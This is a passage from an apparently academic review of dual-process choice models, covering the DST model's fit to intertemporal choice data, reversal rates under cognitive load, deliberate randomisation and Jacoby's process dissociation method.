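The attraction effect here comes entirely from that assumption about attention. A shopper who always deliberated would also choose the target more often with the decoy on offer, 45% of the time against 30%, so the effect is no evidence for two systems here. Unlike menu-specific weights, the extension still lets a researcher recover the ranking, the Luce weights and α. The researcher can use how often people take nothing from each menu to work out how often they notice each set of options, and then what they would choose if they noticed everything. This requires data in which people sometimes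 take nothing, and only because they found nothing available.

### Fitting real choices

Masatlioglu and Vu's main test uses an experiment that Roelofsma and Read designed to see whether choices over time can be intransitive (*Intransitive intertemporal choice*, 2000). The 88 participants chose once from each of the six possible pairs of four delayed payments: 7 Dutch guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks.

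In every pair, most people took the earlier payment, so the pooled choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. They violate the slightly stronger condition of moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires that if most people choose x over y and y over z, the share choosing x over z is at least as large as the smaller of the other two shares. Here 68% chose 7 guilders over 8 and 83% chose 8 over 9, but only 59% chose 7 over 9. A logit model cannot produce this pattern.

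Masatlioglu and Vu compared the DST model with several others. Covariance probit adds normally distributed noise to each option's value, and the noise can be correlated across options. In Tserenjigmid's *The Order-Dependent Luce Model* (2021), an option's Luce weight can depend on its place in an ordering of the menu. The table shows the percentage choosing the earlier payment in each pair and each model's predictions. The typical error is the root mean square of the six differences.

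| Pair (guilders) | Observed | Logit | Covariance probit | Order-dependent Luce | DST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 68 | 51 | 63 | 68 | 63 |
| 7 or 9 | 59 | 63 | 61 | 64 | 63 |
| 7 or 10 | 60 | 73 | 63 | 55 | 63 |
| 8 or 9 | 83 | 62 | 83 | 80 | 79 |
| 8 or 10 | 68 | 72 | 74 | 73 | 73 |
| 9 or 10 | 80 | 62 | 74 | 80 | 75 |
| Typical error (points) | – | 14.5 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Free parameters | – | 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
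| Adjusted R² | – | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Adjusted R² measures how much of the variation in the frequencies a model accounts for, with a penalty for each free parameter. The DST model has the highest adjusted R². It clearly beats logit, but its lead over covariance probit and the order-dependent Luce model is much less secure. Its errors are about the same size as covariance probit's, and it ranks higher because it uses half as many parameters. The order-dependent Luce model has the smallest errors. Its adjusted R² of 0.81 is a doubtful basis for ranking it below the DST model, because Masatlioglu and Vu took the figure from Tserenjigmid's paper instead of recomputing it.

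The data are too few to separate these three models. With 88 people, chance alone moves each observed percentage by four or five points, which is as large as the typical error of all three. All three also score 0.14 on McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares a model's predictions with random guessing, and a model that matched all six frequencies perfectly would score the same.

The other four datasets come from Manzini and Mariotti's experiment on delayed payments, Lea and Ryan's on mate choice in túngara frogs, and two experiments on gambles, one by Caliari and one by Apesteguia and Ballester. The table gives adjusted R² for each, with the number of free parameters in brackets. Nested logit, the third rival, sorts the options into groups whose members compete more closely with each other than with options in other groups.

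| Choices | Menus | Logit | Nested logit | Covariance probit | DST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed payments, 88 people | 6 | 0.45 (3) | 0.87 (5) | 0.89 (8) | 0.95 (4) |
| Delayed payments, 102 people | 11 | 0.94 (3) | 0.98 (5) | 0.99 (8) | 0.99 (4) |
| Mates, 40 to 118 frogs | 4 | 0.76 (2) | 0.66 (3) | 0.62 (3) | 0.85 (3) |
| Gambles, 145 people | 11 | 0.72 (3) | 0.73 (5) | 0.71 (8) | 0.75 (4) |
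| Gambles, 87 people | 36 | 0.87 (8) | 0.95 (10–13) | 0.98 (43) | 0.95 (9) |

The DST model is ahead in three datasets and ties with covariance probit in a fourth. In the last, covariance probit does better, 0.98 against 0.95, but it uses 43 parameters to describe 36 frequencies, while the DST model uses 9. The two models' pseudo-R² values are within 0.01 of each other in all five datasets, so the DST model matches a much more flexible model with fewer parameters. It improves on logit a lot in the first dataset, noticeably in the frogs and the last set of gambles, and only a little in the other two.

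These fits are all in-sample, so they show how closely each model reproduces the choices used to estimate it. A stricter test would be to estimate α and the Luce weights from menus of two and three options, then predict choices from the menu of four. Two of the datasets include the menus needed for this test, but Masatlioglu and Vu do not report it.

### What the estimate of 0.625 depends on

For Roelofsma and Read's data, the estimated deliberation weight α is 0.625. The Luce weights are 0.005 for the 7 guilders, 0.209 for the 8, 0.268 for the 9 and 0.517 for the 10. Because intuition almost never chooses the 7 guilders, the model implies that nearly everyone who takes them is deliberating. The estimate of α is therefore close to 62.3%, the average share of people who took the 7 guilders in the three pairs that included them.

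It also depends on a ranking that Masatlioglu and Vu fixed beforehand, in which earlier payments are better. Their choice among the 24 possible rankings is not counted as a parameter. They justify it by standard theories of discounting and by the data, since the most common pattern was to choose the earlier payment all six times, though only 18% of people did so. The method described earlier for recovering the ranking cannot be used here, because it needs menus of three options and this experiment had only pairs.

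The estimated deliberation weight depends heavily on which payment deliberation is assumed to favour. If deliberation favoured the larger, later payment instead, its weight could be at most 0.17 for the model to match the 83% of people who took 8 guilders over 9. This ranking might fit worse, but it is closer to the usual psychological account. Schneider's model, for example, makes intuition impatient and deliberation willing to wait for more money. Masatlioglu and Vu estimate the reverse, with an impatient deliberate process and an intuition drawn to the largest payment.

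Roelofsma and Read offer a rival explanation that needs no second system. They argue that many people compare the payments one feature at a time. These people choose by the amount of money if the difference is large enough, and otherwise take the earlier payment. Someone who ignores differences of a guilder or two would take 7 over 8, 8 over 9 and 9 over 10, then take 10 over 7. This person's choices are circular, but they could be the same every time. Roelofsma and Read suggest that other people follow the rule that earlier is better.

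### People or occasions

Each person in that experiment made each choice once, and all five datasets pool choices across participants, so the estimated weight could be a share of people. If 62.5% of the 88 people always took the earlier payment and the rest always took the larger one, the group would choose the earlier payment 62.5% of the time in every pair. A DST model with α = 0.625 could match those shares almost exactly, even though no individual's choices varied.

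The individual patterns rule out this extreme version. It implies that at least 62.5% of people chose the earlier payment all six times, but only 18% did. At the other extreme, if all 88 people were identical and made each choice independently, the expected share would be 11%, the product of the six observed frequencies. The actual share is closer to this, but it amounts to about 16 people rather than the expected 9 or 10, which suggests that some people followed a consistent rule. A mixture of several rules, like the one Roelofsma and Read describe, could also produce this result.

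Tsai and Böckenholt (2008), in *On the importance of distinguishing between within- and between-subject effects*, argue that models of intransitive choices over time need to separate variation within a person from differences between people. Research on individuals suggests that this distinction matters. Regenwetter, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice*, fitted 20 models separately to the choices of each of 61 people, using six sets of delayed payments. They found large differences between people but no systematic violations of transitivity. They warn that a model of the "prototypical" decision maker may describe almost no real person.

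Scholten (2017), in *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference*, similarly observes that in the older studies participants made each choice only once and researchers often pooled the results. Dai analysed repeated choices by individuals and found that violations of weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity were all rare. Scholten still defends a model that allows intransitive choices, arguing that such a model need not predict many of them.

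The same defence can be made for the DST model, which satisfies all three conditions when the systems are aligned. But the model most clearly outperformed logit on data that violate moderate transitivity. If that violation comes from pooling people with different tastes, the result is not evidence that two processes operate in each person. The gambling evidence is stronger on this point, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues measured violations separately for each participant.

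### A platform's best list

Masatlioglu and Vu also use the model to ask how an online shop should order its products. They are motivated by the charge that platforms such as Amazon favour their own products in search results. In their model, customers who choose by intuition respond only to position, and higher places on the list have larger Luce weights. Customers who deliberate look at every product and pick the one that seems most valuable. Position can influence this judgement too, because customers may take a high place as a sign of quality.

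The platform earns a different payoff from each product. Listing products from highest to lowest payoff is best for the platform when customers choose intuitively, because they most often choose the products at the top. Whether this order is best overall depends on what customers buy from that list when they deliberate. Masatlioglu and Vu's example has five products, here called A to E, and every customer has α = 1/2.

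| Product | Platform's payoff | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 1.5 |
| B | 4/6 | 1.0 |
| C | 3/6 | 2.0 |
| D | 2/6 | 2.5 |
| E | 1/6 | 0.5 |

First place adds 1.35 to a product's apparent value, and each lower place adds 0.15 less than the one above it. The Luce weights of the five places are in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1. If the platform lists the products in payoff order, it earns 11/18 on average from intuitive choices. Deliberate customers buy D, whose apparent value in fourth place is 2.5 + 0.9 = 3.4, and the platform earns only 1/3 from them. The overall average is 17/36, or about 0.47.

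The best list is C, A, B, E, D. Moving C to the top raises its apparent value to 3.35, and moving D to the bottom lowers D's to 3.25, so deliberate customers now buy C. The platform earns 1/2 from them and 17/30 from intuitive choices, an average of 8/15, or about 0.53. Product E, which is worst for both sides, must be listed above D because deliberate customers would buy D again if it were fourth.

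The change loses the platform 2/45 on each intuitive choice and gains it 1/6 on each deliberate one, so the payoff order remains best until customers deliberate often enough that α exceeds 4/19, or about 0.21. If position has no effect on deliberate judgement, the payoff order is best at every α, because rearranging the list would not change what deliberate customers buy.

A regulator who looks for self-preferencing by checking whether the most profitable product comes first could miss this kind of manipulation. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that the most profitable product is in first or second place in any optimal list, so a less profitable product at the top does not rule out manipulation. In the example, if a higher position makes a product seem better without making it better, the rearrangement lowers the average value of what customers buy from about 2.02 to 1.75. Almost all of that loss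 comes from the choices they deliberate over.

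## How deliberation relates to inconsistency

Estimating the deliberation weight can take thousands of choices, and the datasets just described pool people who answered each question once. A method that needs less data would be to ask each person the same question twice and see how often the answers differ. If deliberation always picks the best option and intuition is partly random, frequent changes in a person's answers reliably indicate little deliberation only when intuition already favours the better option.

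### The reversal rate

Take a menu of two options, and let s be the chance that intuition picks the better one. Under the mixture formula, the person chooses the better option with probability

p = α + (1 − α)s

Two answers differ if the person picks the better option and then the worse one, or the worse one and then the better. Each order has probability p(1 − p), so the reversal rate is 2p(1 − p). Substituting for p gives

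2(1 − α)(1 − s)[α + (1 − α)s]

More deliberation always raises p, but the reversal rate is highest at p = 1/2 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. More deliberation therefore reduces inconsistency if p is above 1/2 and increases it if p is below 1/2. The table compares a person whose intuition is usually right (s = 0.80) with one whose intuition is nearly always wrong (s = 0.05).

| α | p if s = 0.80 | Reversal rate | p if s = 0.05 | Reversal rate |
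|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.255 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If intuition is usually right, inconsistency falls steadily as deliberation increases. If intuition is usually wrong, inconsistency rises more than fivefold before it falls. It peaks where p is 1/2, which is at

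α = (1 − 2s) / (2(1 − s))

or about 0.47 for s = 0.05. Inconsistency returns to its starting level only at twice that weight, so this person would have to deliberate on 95% of occasions to be as consistent as someone with the same intuition who never deliberates. The peak is never above α = 1/2, so beyond that point extra deliberation always makes people more consistent.

Two people in the table contradict themselves at the same rate, 0.095, although one deliberates three quarters of the time and has good intuition and the other never deliberates and has terrible intuition. In the Warwick experiment, answers to repeated questions disagreed 19.3% of the time. If all the pairs of gambles had been equally hard, p would have been 0.89 or 0.11, and the deliberation weight could have been anything from 0 to 0.89.

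Consistency and the quality of choices can therefore move in opposite directions. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that, with the ranking and the Luce weights fixed, raising α improves choices on every menu because the person becomes more likely to choose an option they rank highly. At s = 0.05, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increases the better option's share from 5% to 52.5%, but makes the person's choices almost as unpredictable as coin tosses.

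The canteen regular shows both effects. The table compares the regular's reversal rates with those of someone who has the same Luce weights but never deliberates.

| Menu | Chance that intuition picks the better dish | Reversal rate, α = 0 | Reversal rate, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta | 62.5% | 46.9% | 34.9% |
| Pasta, salad | 40% | 48.0% | 46.1% |
| Soup, salad | 28.6% | 40.8% | 49.0% |

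Deliberation makes the regular much more consistent when choosing between soup and pasta and less consistent when choosing between soup and salad. It barely changes consistency for the third pair. A researcher who averaged the three pairs would find that inconsistency fell only slightly, from 45% to 43%, and might conclude that deliberation hardly matters.

The reversal rate can help determine whether α is a share of people or a share of occasions, which the pooled datasets left unresolved. Suppose half of a group always deliberates, the other half never does, and s is 0.05. The group chooses the better option 52.5% of the time, as it would if everyone deliberated on half of all occasions. But the deliberators never change their answers and the others rarely do, so only 4.75% of repeated answers differ, compared with about 50% if everyone deliberated half the time. Asking everyone the same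 question twice would distinguish the two explanations, provided that people do not remember and repeat their first answer.

### Loading the memory

To learn whether deliberation increases or decreases inconsistency, an experimenter has to change how much people deliberate. The usual method is cognitive load, in which people hold something in memory while they choose, leaving less working memory for deliberation.

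Drichoutis and Nayga (2017), in *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, did this with 178 students at the Agricultural University of Athens. Before each task, students saw a number for four seconds, which they had to type in afterwards. The number had eight digits for 87 students and one digit for the other 91. A correct number was worth €9 if the computer picked that task for payment, more than a correct answer to any of the arithmetic questions, so that students would prioritize the memory task.

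The main task had 60 budgets. In each, the student divided points between an orange and a brown account, knowing that only one would pay and that each was equally likely to be chosen. Prices varied, so giving up a point in one account could buy more or less than a point in the other. By design, no budget appeared twice, and the researchers measured consistency across different budgets instead of counting reversals. If a student picks bundle X when Y is affordable, and later picks Y when X is affordable with points to spare, no fixed ranking can explain both choices.

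One of their measures, Afriat's index, is the fraction to which the budgets must shrink before all such contradictions disappear. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions. Simulated students who chose at random scored 0.78 on average, and only 2 in 50,000 scored above 0.95.

| | One digit | Eight digits |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications answered correctly | 55.8% | 39.1% |
| Additions answered correctly | 91.9% | 86.0% |
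| Afriat's index, average | 0.927 | 0.939 |
| Choices out of 60 that one ranking can explain, median | 54 | 53 |

The cognitive load made arithmetic harder but had no detectable effect on consistency, even though the sample was large enough to give a good chance of detecting a small effect. Drichoutis and Nayga report the same result from two experiments in the version published in 2020.

A student could get a perfect 1 on this test without thinking, by putting every point in the orange account, because those choices fit a preference for orange points. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever orange points cost more, this student would earn less on average than by choosing the other account. Drichoutis and Nayga therefore also scored each student's choices together with a mirror image in which the accounts were swapped, which detects this kind of habit. The average index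 fell to 0.88 with eight digits and 0.89 with one, and the difference was still not significant.

This result fits neither column of the first table well. If intuition were right 80% of the time, less deliberation should have made the students less consistent. If intuition were usually wrong, consistency could have stayed the same only if the load moved students from one side of the peak to the other, say from a deliberation weight of 0.95 to almost 0. They would then have chosen very different bundles, but the load did not change their attitude to risk or how often they picked a bundle that was plainly worse than another. More likely, intuition handles these budgets as well as deliberation does, or the load did not reduce deliberation on them. The budgets seem to have been undemanding, since students recalled all eight digits after 37% of budget choices but after only 9% of multiplications.

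Drichoutis and Nayga describe a similar experiment by Castillo and colleagues, who asked confirmed morning types and evening types to do the budget task at either a good or a bad time of day for them. Those who came at the bad time said they felt sleepier, but their choices were just as consistent. The experiment did not test whether their reasoning was worse.

In a study by Dominiak and Duersch (2024), people chose between pairs of prospects while doing a memory task. The load affected decisions with risky outcomes, but people under load were just as good at preferring more money to less. The mixture predicts this second result if intuition is almost never wrong about such choices. With s at 0.99, cutting α from 0.5 to 0 would raise the reversal rate only from 1% to 2%.

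Time limits are another way to restrict deliberation, but they are harder to interpret. Drichoutis and Nayga cite Deck and colleagues, who compared four ways of imposing cognitive load and found that memorising numbers and recalling sounds worked more reliably than time pressure. A deadline can also make people less consistent by cutting their deliberation short, even if they don't switch to intuition. In the model with limited thinking time, a shorter deadline moves choices back towards the person's initial bias.

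### People who reason better

Experiments that measure stable reasoning ability give a clearer result than those that impose a temporary load. Students in the Athens study first took a nine-item version of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with visual patterns. For each extra item a student got right, about 0.9 more of their 60 choices fitted a single ranking. According to Drichoutis and Nayga, Choi and colleagues found in 2014 that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test also made more consistent budget choices. Each question in that test has a tempting wrong answer, so it comes closer than Raven's matrices to measuring how often deliberation overrides intuition.

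Both results fit the case in which intuition is usually right and deliberation steadily reduces inconsistency. They also fit the case in which intuition is usually wrong and inconsistency rises with deliberation before falling, as long as most participants are past the peak. If participants lay on both sides of the peak, those near it would be the least consistent, and a straight-line regression of inconsistency on ability could find no relationship.

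Ability may also affect choices without changing α. Someone who is good at reasoning might deliberate no more often than others but have better intuitions, perhaps because they have solved similar problems before. Masatlioglu and Vu show that shifting the Luce weights towards preferred options improves choices just as raising α does. We cannot tell from reversal rates whether α or the Luce weights have changed.

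### Random errors and systematic ones

A person who errs at random sometimes picks the worse option and sometimes the better one, which shows up as reversals. A strong enough systematic bias produces almost no reversals, because the person keeps making the same mistake. Random errors can, however, look like a preference.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, studied this problem in a large sample of the Danish population. Earlier experiments had found that people who score lower on tests of cognitive ability are more averse to risk. Many of these experiments used a list of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, in which the riskier one improved from row to row. A person who never errs picks the safer gamble at first and switches once, and an early switch indicates little aversion to risk.

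In Andersson and colleagues' illustration, Ann and Beth have the same attitude to risk, but Beth sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the list has ten rows, Ann switches after the third, and Beth picks the wrong gamble 10% of the time. Ann makes three safe choices. Beth makes 3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.4 on average, so she looks more cautious than Ann, because she has more rows in which to err towards safety. On a list where Ann switches after the seventh row, Beth would average 6.6 safe choices to Ann's seven and look less cautious.

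The Danish participants answered both kinds of list. Those with lower ability appeared more risk averse on one and less risk averse on the other, as we would expect if ability affected how many errors people made but not their attitude to risk. When the researchers estimated both noise and risk aversion, ability predicted noise but not risk aversion. Beth's errors fit the tremble model, in which intuition picks each gamble half the time. The reversal rate is then (1 − α²)/2, where α is the deliberation weight, so it always falls as α rises. Her 10% error rate corresponds to an α of 0.8 and a reversal rate of 18%.

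The same worry applies to experiments on cognitive load. Several, including one by Deck and Jahedi, found that people under load become more averse to risk. This could mean that people intuitively prefer the safer gamble, or that load made their choices noisier and the questions left more room to err that way.

Noise can produce choices that look like a bias. Most people prefer a small sure amount to a larger amount they will probably win, but when both chances shrink by the same factor, most switch to the larger prize. Economists call this the common ratio effect and usually explain it by saying that people are drawn to certainty. *Noise and Bias* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani, 2025) describes an alternative explanation by McGranaghan and colleagues, based on noise. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so mistakes become more common.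 Under the softmax rule, someone who chose the smaller prize 88% of the time when it was certain would choose it only 62% of the time after the division. If this person made both choices, they would switch from the smaller prize to the larger one 33% of the time and in the opposite direction only 7% of the time, which a researcher could easily mistake for a bias.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues separate deliberation from inconsistency with a model much like the general mixture. With some probability, the person suppresses a simple shortcut, such as always taking a sure amount, and weighs the options instead. Unlike in the DST model, this deliberate process makes mistakes, especially when the options are close in value. The shortcut helps or hurts depending on whether the sure amount is the better option.

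Suppose the person deliberates 60% of the time and the sure amount is only slightly better than the gamble. Deliberation is then little better than a coin toss and the shortcut is right, so the person errs about 30% of the time. If the gamble becomes slightly better instead, deliberation is about as unreliable as before but the shortcut is now wrong, so errors jump to about 70%. Noise alone would produce no jump, because errors would be close to 50% in both cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the jump in their experiment with sure amounts. In another experiment, which tested whether people cling to their initial beliefs when new evidence arrives, errors were again more common when the shortcut was wrong, for choices of similar difficulty.

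The reversal rate would not show this jump, because it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on one side and 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 on the other. It measures how variable choices are, but not which option is chosen more often.

Noisy deliberation gives another reason why thinking more can make people less consistent. Suppose that deliberation finds the better option 90% of the time, while a habit finds it either 95% or 5% of the time, depending on the question. Someone who always deliberates reverses 18% of their answers, and someone who always follows the habit reverses 9.5%, whether the habit is usually right or usually wrong. A habit of avoiding the worst outcome could likewise explain why people in the Warwick experiment grew more consistent without choosing better.

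Whether intuition helps or misleads depends partly on the question. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer, 2016) compares versions of the same kind of problem. In one version the tempting answer was wrong, and in the other it was right or there was no tempting answer. The 158 participants answered each version once, so the experiment did not measure reversals. Repeating such pairs under a memory load would test the mixture directly. People who normally deliberate about half the time should become more consistent under load where intuition is wrong and less consistent where it is right.

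### Changing answers on purpose

The discussion so far treats changed answers as a failure of one process or the other. But if people sometimes vary their answers on purpose, they may have thought hard about each one.

Someone who maximises expected utility gains nothing by deliberately varying their choices, because a mixture of two gambles is worth a weighted average of the two and cannot beat the better one. In one version of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model of deliberate mixing, the person is unsure how to value money. They consider several utility functions, work out the sure amount a gamble is worth under each, and judge the gamble by the lowest amount.

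A simplified example shows why such a person would choose at random. Suppose someone scores gambles on two criteria and cares only about the lower score. Gamble A scores 6 and 2, and gamble B scores 2 and 6, so each is worth 2. Tossing a coin between them averages 4 on both criteria, so it is worth 4. If asked repeatedly to choose between A and B, this person would deliberately pick each half the time, and so would change their answer from one time to the next half the time.

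If gamble C, which scores 3 on both criteria, is added, the coin toss between A and B is still best, so the person never picks C. If B is then withdrawn, mixing A with C gives a lower worse score than C alone, so the person always takes C. A's probability has fallen from 50% to zero because an option was removed. This violates regularity, so no DST model could produce it. But a researcher who saw only the choices between A and B and fitted the DST model to them would conclude that the person deliberates at most half the time, because the model reaches 50% only when intuition favours the worse option or deliberation is absent.

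Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues attribute deliberate randomisation and the attraction of certainty to the same caution. If a person has a finite number of utility functions in mind, they strictly prefer to randomise in some choices if and only if they also violate expected utility by favouring sure outcomes.

There is evidence that some people like to randomise. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report a study by Dwenger and colleagues of university admissions in Germany, where applicants submit several rankings of universities at the same time and only one, chosen at random, counts. Many submitted conflicting rankings, even when they had no strategic reason to. In a survey, applicants indicated that they did this intentionally. In an experiment by Kircher and colleagues, people could keep €7.50 and give another person nothing, split the money so that each got €5, or take a lottery between the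 two. About a third took the lottery.

These studies show that people will choose to randomise when offered the chance, but not that deliberate randomising explains why they change their answers when a question is repeated without warning. Agranov and Ortoleva found that students who varied their answers when they knew the question would be repeated also tended to vary them when the repeats were far apart and unannounced. A shared cause is plausible, but it need not be a taste for randomising, since people who find these gambles hard to compare might waver in both settings.

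*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) calls the main rival explanation strength of preference. People change their answers more often when the options are close in value, because a little noise is then enough to affect which one they choose. Agranov and Ortoleva's students varied their answers almost entirely on questions where no option was obviously better. This fits both explanations, because near-ties are the easiest choices to get wrong and also the ones where hedging gives up the least value.

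Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, tried to separate difficulty from the reasons for hedging. They repeated the earlier design with lotteries and again found that people changed their answers, but neither the difficulty of the question nor cognitive load explained how often they did so. People varied more when the lotteries' striking features favored different choices, such as when one lottery had the better chance of the best prize and the other had the smaller chance of the worst. That conflict is a good reason to hedge, but we would also expect more variation if people's attention moved between the two features from one occasion to the next, in which case the variation would be unintentional.

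In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli recorded how people moved the mouse towards their chosen lottery. A path that bends towards the other lottery suggests the person was torn. When the researchers announced three repeats in a row, 65% of participants changed at least one answer. Their paths bent most on the first choice and became much straighter afterwards, as if they had planned all three answers at the start. When the repeats were far apart and unannounced, 84% changed an answer, and their paths stayed equally bent from one repeat to the next.

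Adamo and Coricelli take this as a sign that people were also balancing their answers over time in the distant repeats. This is less convincing than the evidence from the announced repeats, because participants did not know that a question would return and would have needed to remember their earlier answers to balance them. People who found the question just as hard each time and decided afresh could equally have produced the steady paths. In the distant repeats, 24% of participants changed their answer to questions where one lottery was plainly better. Nobody gains by mixing in a worse lottery, so at least those reversals look like mistakes.

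The evidence for deliberate randomisation is strongest when people know that a question is about to be repeated. When they do not, mistakes, shifting attention and hedging may all contribute to reversals. An experimenter who wants to use reversals to estimate the deliberation weight should at least avoid announcing the repeats, and should include some questions with a clear best answer, because hedging cannot explain reversals on those. Even on these questions, a low reversal rate could come from reliable intuition rather than deliberation, and a person who always gets them wrong would look perfectly consistent.

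## Estimating the weight in judgement tasks

In the 1990s, psychologists found a way to tell deliberation from good intuition without repeating a question. They asked each question in two versions, one where intuition favours the right answer and one where it favours the wrong one. Comparing the answers to the two versions gives a weight of the same form as α. Psychologists were estimating this weight more than 30 years before Masatlioglu and Vu proposed the DST model.

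### Process dissociation

The psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced the method, process dissociation, in 1991 to separate conscious recollection from the automatic effects of memory. He thought that no memory test measures only one of them. Payne (2008), in *What Mistakes Disclose*, describes how Jacoby and colleagues did this with word stems. People studied words such as "water" and later completed stems such as "wat–". In one condition they tried to complete the stem with a studied word, or with the first word that came to mind if they could not remember one. In the other they had to avoid the studied words. Anyone who still wrote "water" in the second condition had failed to recollect studying it, and the word had come to mind automatically.

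The same reasoning works for judgement problems. Let C be the probability that deliberation settles the answer, and let A be the probability that intuition, when it decides, gives the answer it usually favours. If both processes favour the right answer, a person can reach it either way:

P(right answer, aligned version) = C + (1 − C)A

If intuition favours the wrong answer, the person gives that answer only when deliberation fails and intuition follows its usual lean:

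P(intuitive error, conflict version) = (1 − C)A

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves C, and dividing the second by 1 − C gives A. If people are right on 90% of aligned problems and make the intuitive error on 30% of conflict problems, then C = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and A = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

C is the deliberation weight α, and A describes the intuitive choice rule. On the conflict version, intuition gives the right answer with probability 1 − A, or 0.25, so the mixture formula gives a proportion of right answers of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70, which matches the 30% error rate. A researcher who attributed every right answer on a conflict problem to deliberation would estimate the weight at 0.70 instead of 0.60.

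Process dissociation needs only two options, whereas the recovery method for the DST model needs a third. But the researcher has to know beforehand which answer each process favours, and has to reverse the answer intuition favours without changing anything else. This is fairly easy with probability puzzles and much harder with a choice between soup and salad. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* applies the method to a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. It assumes that people intuitively reject $2 out of $10 as unfair but accept it out of self-interest when they deliberate. If some people reject the offer after careful thought, C does not measure their deliberation.

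### Moving one estimate at a time

Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2006), in *Automatic and Controlled Components of Judgment and Decision Making*, used the method on problems that psychologists had designed to reveal biases. In one type, a group contains 85 lawyers and 15 engineers, and a description of someone picked at random sounds a little like an engineer. The numbers favour "lawyer" but the resemblance favours "engineer". Swapping the numbers produces the aligned version. In another type, people choose between a 2 in 10 chance of winning and a 19 in 100 chance, which has more winning tickets but slightly worse odds. Other problems tested whether people multiply the probabilities of two events that both have to happen, and whether they trust a large sample over a small one.

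Each of the four experiments changed something that should affect only one of the two processes. The table shows the average estimates without and with each change.

| Change | C without | C with | A without | A with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to reason like a scientist instead of using intuition | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Remembering seven digits instead of one | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
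| Practice on similar problems where the intuitive answer is right | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Practice on formal reasoning problems | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The instructions and the memory load changed C but left A about the same, while practice in trusting intuition changed A but left C about the same. The effect of formal practice on C was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant.

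The memory load results also show why an effect of deliberation can be hard to detect. The load raised intuitive errors on conflict problems from 46% to 57% but lowered right answers on aligned problems only from 80% to 79%. With A at about 0.78, the equations predict a similar difference, since reducing C by 0.12 would raise intuitive errors on conflict problems by about nine points and lower right answers on aligned ones by about three.

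These estimates are rough. After exclusions, the first experiment had 19 people in each condition, too few to show that A was unchanged. In the last two experiments, each person's estimates came from three aligned problems and three conflict problems, so an individual's C could only be a multiple of one third. Ferreira and colleagues also had to drop anyone who never made an intuitive error, because the method cannot estimate A for them. This excluded 2.5% of participants in the first experiment and 34.6% in the last. These people probably deliberated more than most, so the average values of C are likely to be too low. When Ferreira and colleagues repeated the analysis on pooled answers, which let them keep everyone, they found the same pattern.

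C is also a narrower measure than good judgement, because it is the probability of following a statistical rule, and the rule does not always give the best answer. One practice problem for the third experiment described someone from a group of 80 men and 20 women, and mentioned that the person had breast-fed children and had two X chromosomes. Based on the group's proportions alone, the person is probably a man, but the description makes it clear that she is a woman.

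### What the equations assume

Jacoby assumed that the two processes are independent, so that whether deliberation settles an answer does not depend on what intuition would have answered. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, calls this probably the most problematic of the method's assumptions. If it fails, the method can misestimate A. Suppose half of a group has C = 0.9 and A = 0.9, and the other half has C = 0.3 and A = 0.6. The pooled group is right on 85.5% of aligned problems and makes the intuitive error on 25.5% of conflict problems. From these rates, the method correctly estimates the average C as 0.60, but it estimates the average A as 0.64 when the true value is 0.75.

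The estimate of C is still correct because the subtraction removes all the answers that intuition settled, whichever people or problems they came from. A more important assumption for estimating the deliberation weight is that C and A are the same on both versions of a problem. Suppose people deliberate on 60% of conflict problems but only 20% of aligned ones, and A is 0.75. They will be right on 80% of aligned problems and make the intuitive error on 30% of conflict problems, so the estimate of C will be 0.50, which is wrong for both versions.

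There is some reason to suspect such a difference. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews studies in which people who gave the intuitive answer were slower and less confident on conflict problems than on matched problems without a conflict. They may have noticed that something was wrong, and some of those who noticed may then have deliberated.

Jacoby argued that researchers could test the independence assumption by looking for conditions that change one estimate but not the other. Balota cites a review of 20 memory studies in which factors such as divided attention and old age changed the estimate of recollection by 0.24 on average and the estimate of automatic memory by only 0.002. Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman objected that the two estimates were correlated in their memory experiments. Jacoby and Patrick Shrout replied that averaging over people or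 words can create such correlations even if the processes are independent on each occasion.

That reply also weakens one argument for independence in judgement. Ferreira and colleagues found almost no correlation between C and A across their participants (−0.08) and took this as support for independence. But if the reply is right, a lack of correlation between averages does not show that the processes are independent on each occasion either.

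### If intuition takes precedence

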